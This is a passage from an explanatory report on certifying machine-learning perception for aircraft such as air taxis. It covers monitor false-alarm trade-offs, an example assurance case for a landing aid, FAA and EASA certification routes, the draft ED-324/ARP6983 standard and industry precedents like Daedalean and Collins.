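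The standard prohibits flight wherever no backup is available. An air taxi would therefore need enough energy at takeoff to try again or reach another landing site, which would reduce its range or payload. How much reserve it needs depends on the false alarm rate. With energy for three approaches and a 5.8% chance of a false alarm on each, the monitor would wrongly reject all three on about 1 flight in 5,000. The monitor misses dangerous errors far less often than that, so false alarms could become the larger hazard.

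Only one alarm in 590 is real, but a third alarm in a row is much stronger evidence of a real obstacle than the first. An obstacle left on the pad would trigger the monitor every time, whereas independent false alarms rarely repeat. With the same figures, about a third of all triple alarms would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in a million frames would make three independent false alarms in a row extremely rare, so the aircraft could treat repeated alarms as real and divert. It would still need somewhere to land, such as a second vertiport within range whose own sensors could confirm that its pad was clear.

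## Presenting the evidence to the aviation authorities

An applicant for certification has to turn test results, proofs and monitor designs into an argument that an authority's engineers can check. For learned perception, the applicant and the authority must first agree on what evidence would be convincing, because no published standard covers it yet. As of the start of December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have approved a safety-critical learned perception function for civil aircraft. The most advanced candidate helps a pilot spot other traffic and needs assurance level C, while an air taxi that lands itself would probably need the stricter level A or B.

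### What an applicant submits

The FAA has full sets of design rules for aeroplanes and helicopters, but not for powered-lift aircraft, so it builds a set for each powered-lift design from the existing rules. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the issue papers in which the FAA records its negotiations with the applicant. The G-1 issue paper identifies the airworthiness standards that the design has to meet. Agreeing on it takes a long time because the applicant must support its proposals with large amounts of reliability data. The G-2 covers how the applicant shows compliance. The FAA can also write an issue paper on a single novel feature, such as a neural network.

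EASA adds requirements for novel features through special conditions and settles how to meet them in documents called certification review items. EASA says it already applies its concept papers on AI to certification projects in this way.

Reviewers usually audit aviation software four times, looking in turn at the plans, the development, the verification results and the finished product. For AI, EASA suggests that they also ask what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, how anyone would notice declining performance in service, and which evidence needs an independent assessor rather than direct review by the authority. Because a reviewer can't look through a million labelled images the way they can read a few thousand lines of code, part of the review has to rely on sampling or on someone else's check.

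### An assurance case for a landing aid

An assurance case states a claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. For example, an invented landing aid uses a neural network to find a runway's corners and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from its intended path. It is used only in daylight with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, so the pilot can also see the runway. Suppose the safety assessment classes misleading guidance as a major failure, which sets a limit of one per 100,000 flight hours and requires level C. The top claim is that, in these conditions, the aid gives misleading guidance without a warning no more often than that limit allows.

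| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The error limits are tight enough | Error budget, closed-loop analysis, trials with pilots in a simulator | Pilots may follow an error that grows slowly |
| The test approaches represent service | Image counts for each combination of conditions, label checks, test airports absent from training | The list of conditions may be incomplete |
| The network rarely misleads | 6,000 independent approaches without misleading guidance | The result depends on which approaches engineers chose |
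| The monitor catches most remaining errors | 300 staged errors, all caught | Real errors may differ from staged ones |
| The aircraft's computer reproduces the tested network | Limits on rounding differences and delay, ordinary software evidence | Engineers may have checked the rounding limit only on samples |

By the zero-failure rule, the network misleads on at most 1 approach in 2,000 and the monitor misses at most 1 error in 100. With two landings per flight hour, the rate of misleading guidance without a warning is at most

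2 × (1 ÷ 2,000) × (1 ÷ 100) = 10⁻⁵

This just meets the limit. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the two hold together with at least 90% confidence.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the test approaches represent those flown in service. If 1 landing in 10,000 is on a runway with temporary markings that the tests left out, and both the network and the monitor fail there, those landings alone would cause misleading guidance at 20 times the permitted rate of 1 in 200,000 landings. Testing another 6,000 ordinary approaches would not reveal the problem. A reviewer would learn more by asking who drew up the list of test conditions, which incident reports they used, and how the aid responds to a runway outside the list.

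The same argument is far harder to make for an aircraft without a pilot. If every undetected error were catastrophic, the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ would apply, and with the same monitor the applicant would need 60 million clean approaches instead of 6,000.

An assurance case can also give false confidence because its author sets out to support a claim. Reviewers can guard against this by looking for evidence against each sub-claim, such as test runs the applicant excluded.

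### Lists of evidence

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of development together with a statement about it that someone can verify. A folder of test images isn't evidence by this definition, but it becomes evidence with a statement such as "none of these runways appears in the training data". They wrote their list to inform FAA policy and industry standards. Besides evidence about the data, it includes:

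- the requirements, including safety constraints and operating conditions
- the choice of learning algorithm and the model's design, complexity and performance
- the model's performance during development, after training ends, and after conversion for the aircraft
- the conversion itself
- integration into the component and then into the larger system
- verification and validation of all of these

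They ask for requirements that are realizable as well as consistent. Suppose one rule requires an air taxi to abort its landing if the pad is blocked, and another requires it to land if the battery is below its reserve. The rules are consistent because the software can obey both in most situations, but they aren't realizable because no action obeys both when the pad is blocked and the battery is low. Formal tools can find such a conflict before anyone trains a network.

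Another part of the list sorts data by their relation to the operational design domain. An input that engineers have put on the wrong side of the domain's boundary is called a "novelty", and it reveals a mistake in how they defined the domain. Novelties matter to the weakest part of the landing-aid case because, if flight tests keep turning them up, the list of conditions is probably still incomplete.

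Agogino and colleagues also suggest measuring how well a data set covers the requirements. For a rule that the aircraft may continue only if the pad is in sight and clear, the data would need examples in which each condition affects the outcome, much as MC/DC requires of code tests. Because one example of each is enough for full coverage, the measure can reveal a gap in the data but can't show that the network is reliable.

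An FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses verification methods, runtime assurance and contingency management. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The report came out in June 2026, but the project ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It ended a year before EASA proposed its rules, so the report's recommendations do not assess those rules.

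### The American and European routes

The FAA starts from individual applications and expects general standards to follow, while EASA writes general requirements first. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the two approaches from the viewpoint of manufacturers in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

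The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and used what it learned in its 2024 roadmap. Under the roadmap, the FAA keeps existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, starts with functions of low criticality, and uses experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights to gain experience. The roadmap's first worked example is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because a mistake would have little effect, so it was rated level D. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. This work produced an approved issue paper on how to show compliance for several types of equipment.

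EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and then a series of concept papers. On 10 November 2025 it issued a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. The second proposal was planned for 2026 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*), and as of 10 September 2026 EASA had not published it or answered the comments on the first (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The phase of EASA's programme that includes this rulemaking runs until 2027 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

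The routes differ less in practice. EASA already handles individual applications through special conditions, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA's proposal encourages "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. Both authorities want frozen networks at first. Neither lowers a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system.

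EASA and the FAA differ more over what to examine. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's guidance covers the whole learning process, while the FAA worries that too much attention to process will leave the finished model under-examined. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples below apply these characteristics to the invented landing aid.

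| Characteristic | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Corners within 1.4 pixels of their labels at 1,000 metres |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operating conditions | No guidance when the runway is out of view |
| Expected error | Error when the model makes predictions | Average corner error at new airports |
| Confidence | Statistical strength of the result | 95% confidence that at most 1 approach in 2,000 is misleading |
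| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Movement of the corners when the image darkens by a tenth |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images for every permitted combination of distance, angle and light |

Examiners can catch a fault in the finished model whatever its cause, but only if the test data reveal it. To learn why the test data have a gap, they can examine the development process. The landing-aid case needs both kinds of examination because its weakest point concerns how people chose the data.

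Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that applicants may have to certify the same system twice, and that the cost could keep machine learning off aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects, a common standard, and wider use of the agreement under which the United States and the European Union accept each other's findings.

The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the FAA's route more predictable. It would require the agency to publish a plan for improving issue papers, with a stable policy on subjects that often come up in them. The agency would also have to set expected timelines, but a Senate committee amended the bill to make these explicitly non-binding. The committee passed the bill on 22 July 2026 with three votes against. Inman and colleagues report that on 3 August it was waiting for a vote by the full Senate, and the House version was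 still in committee. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill sets no technical requirements for learned perception. Its most relevant provision would require the FAA to state how far manufacturers may use industry standards to show compliance, though the agency would keep sole discretion over the decision.

### The joint standard

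The industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that both authorities will accept it, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The standard's first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that are trained offline by supervised learning and don't change in service. Developers still assess hazards in the usual way, and they can use the standard only if the resulting assurance level is C or lower. The standard doesn't cover information security or human factors.

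The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, which groups one or more models with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For the landing aid, this might include the code that crops the image and the network that finds the corners. The grouping is sensible because a faulty crop can cause even a good network to produce a wrong output.

The draft's objectives follow the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance, from requirements and data to the converted model, and are stricter where a failure would be more serious. Existing standards still govern the aircraft as a whole and the ordinary software and hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that testing the converted software or hardware by itself can't show that the model still performs as required. Engineers have to install the converted model in the wider system and then compare it with the trained one.

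The committee has repeatedly needed more time. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting information, use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. EASA wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking, but closed comments on its first proposal before the standard was published.

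### How far the rules reach

None of these documents gives the developer of a pilotless air taxi a complete route to approval.

| Document | Human role | Learning covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | AI assists people or works with them | Supervised and unsupervised | Proposed rules, comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds operations with little or no human intervention | Adds reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI | Draft guidance, comments closed in August 2026 |
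| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft, up to level C | Supervised, offline | Draft |

EASA's AI levels depend on what people do as well as on the software. At Level 2, the AI can act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, a person intervenes little or not at all in real time. A landing system might therefore qualify as Level 2 if a remote pilot watches it throughout the approach, but the same system would be Level 3 if that pilot were looking after several aircraft. The business case for pilotless air taxis depends on having one pilot look after several aircraft, an arrangement the proposed rules don't cover.

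The cap at level C is a separate obstacle. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will at first refuse applications with learned components at those levels. An uncrewed aircraft can use the draft standard for a less critical function, such as a detector that only advises a remote operator, but not for a detector whose failure would be catastrophic. Runtime assurance might keep the network at level C, but only with a verified backup that can find a clear pad.

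### What the authorities have approved

In October 2025 AOPA, a US pilots' association, reported that no safety-critical AI technology had been certified for civil aviation. The closest candidate was a traffic detection system from the Swiss company Daedalean, and its approval does not appear to have been announced since.

The system uses cameras to find other aircraft and warn the pilot. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (June 2025) reported that the FAA and EASA were reviewing both at level C and had completed two of the four audits. If the audits followed the usual order, the audit of the verification results, which matters most for a learned system, had not yet taken place.

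The expected date has slipped several times. Daedalean's early roadmap gave 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and by mid-2025 Daedalean was aiming for the end of that year. Destinus (2026), which makes civil and military flight technology, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026 and said the civil work would continue.

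In an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, described the company's evidence. Daedalean collects images by flying an aeroplane and a helicopter over regions of Europe and the United States that range from deserts to mountains. It trains the network, verifies it on a separate data set and then locks it. Both authorities want this kind of process, but Gouverneur gave no miss rate or number of test encounters, so outsiders can't judge the results from his account.

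Landing guidance is further from approval. Daedalean had planned to certify it at level C as a pilot aid in 2023 and upgrade it to level B for emergency automatic landing in 2024. Gouverneur said in 2025 that the company had flown a 130-kilometre circuit without satellite navigation in a helicopter belonging to the avionics maker Moog, using optical guidance for the landing. The system can use either the standard helipad "H" or a symbol similar to a QR code. The technology for finding a safe place to land away from a prepared site, which an air taxi might need to do in an emergency, was less mature.

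The approved Collins issue paper is a precedent for an altitude adviser at level D, but air taxi developers need precedents for perception. Evans reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told a panel that only three functions in the company's autonomy system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. All three depend on perception.

### Existing principles or new ones

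Kyle Ford of Collins told the same panel, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." In his view, engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. Because a frozen network is deterministic, the usual safety logic still applies. Jon Damush, who heads the avionics company uAvionix, pointed out that US rules often let applicants show compliance "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator". Under that wording, the regulator can accept new kinds of evidence, including simulation, without new regulations.

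SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written jointly with EUROCAE, disagrees. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it argues that existing standards don't cover requirements and designs that come from data, and offer no way to judge whether the data are sufficient.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Ford is discussing the safety of the whole function, for which the joint committee also keeps the existing standards. The committee wants new rules for the step between the requirements and the trained model. Cofer, another Collins engineer, co-wrote the paper that calls for finishing the joint standard.

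The harder disagreement is about how much the Collins precedent proves. The altitude adviser's network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could in principle calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. No algorithm can calculate the right answer when the task is to recognise a suitcase on a landing pad. Ford's principle of verifying behaviour works well when someone can define correct behaviour, but Goodloe objects that nobody can define it for perception. Durand accepts that proving that training data represent the operating conditions is hard, but he considers it manageable with rigour and documentation, a view that no completed approval has yet tested.

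The Overarching Properties offer a third approach, which specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry began developing in the mid-2010s. Instead of following a prescribed list of activities, an applicant argues that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the written description of its behaviour is correct and complete for what the aircraft needs.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as described in foreseeable operating conditions.
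- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Agogino and colleagues use a similar test, asking whether a learned component contributes correctly to a validated purpose and whether its effects on safety are benign.

For the landing aid, the error limits and the operational design domain belong under intent, and the 6,000 approaches belong under correctness. Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. Engineers can't remove unwanted behaviour from a network the way they can remove leftover code from ordinary software, because the same parameters help produce both wanted and unwanted answers. They can show that the aid withholds guidance outside its operating conditions, but inside those conditions the network might still rely on irrelevant features, such as a simulator's textures.

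The three properties aren't specific to any technology, so they could apply to reinforcement learning or a later method without a new standard for each. But they don't define how much evidence is enough. Two reviewers could read the same landing-aid case and disagree about whether 6,000 approaches are representative of service, and the applicant would have no agreed threshold to cite.
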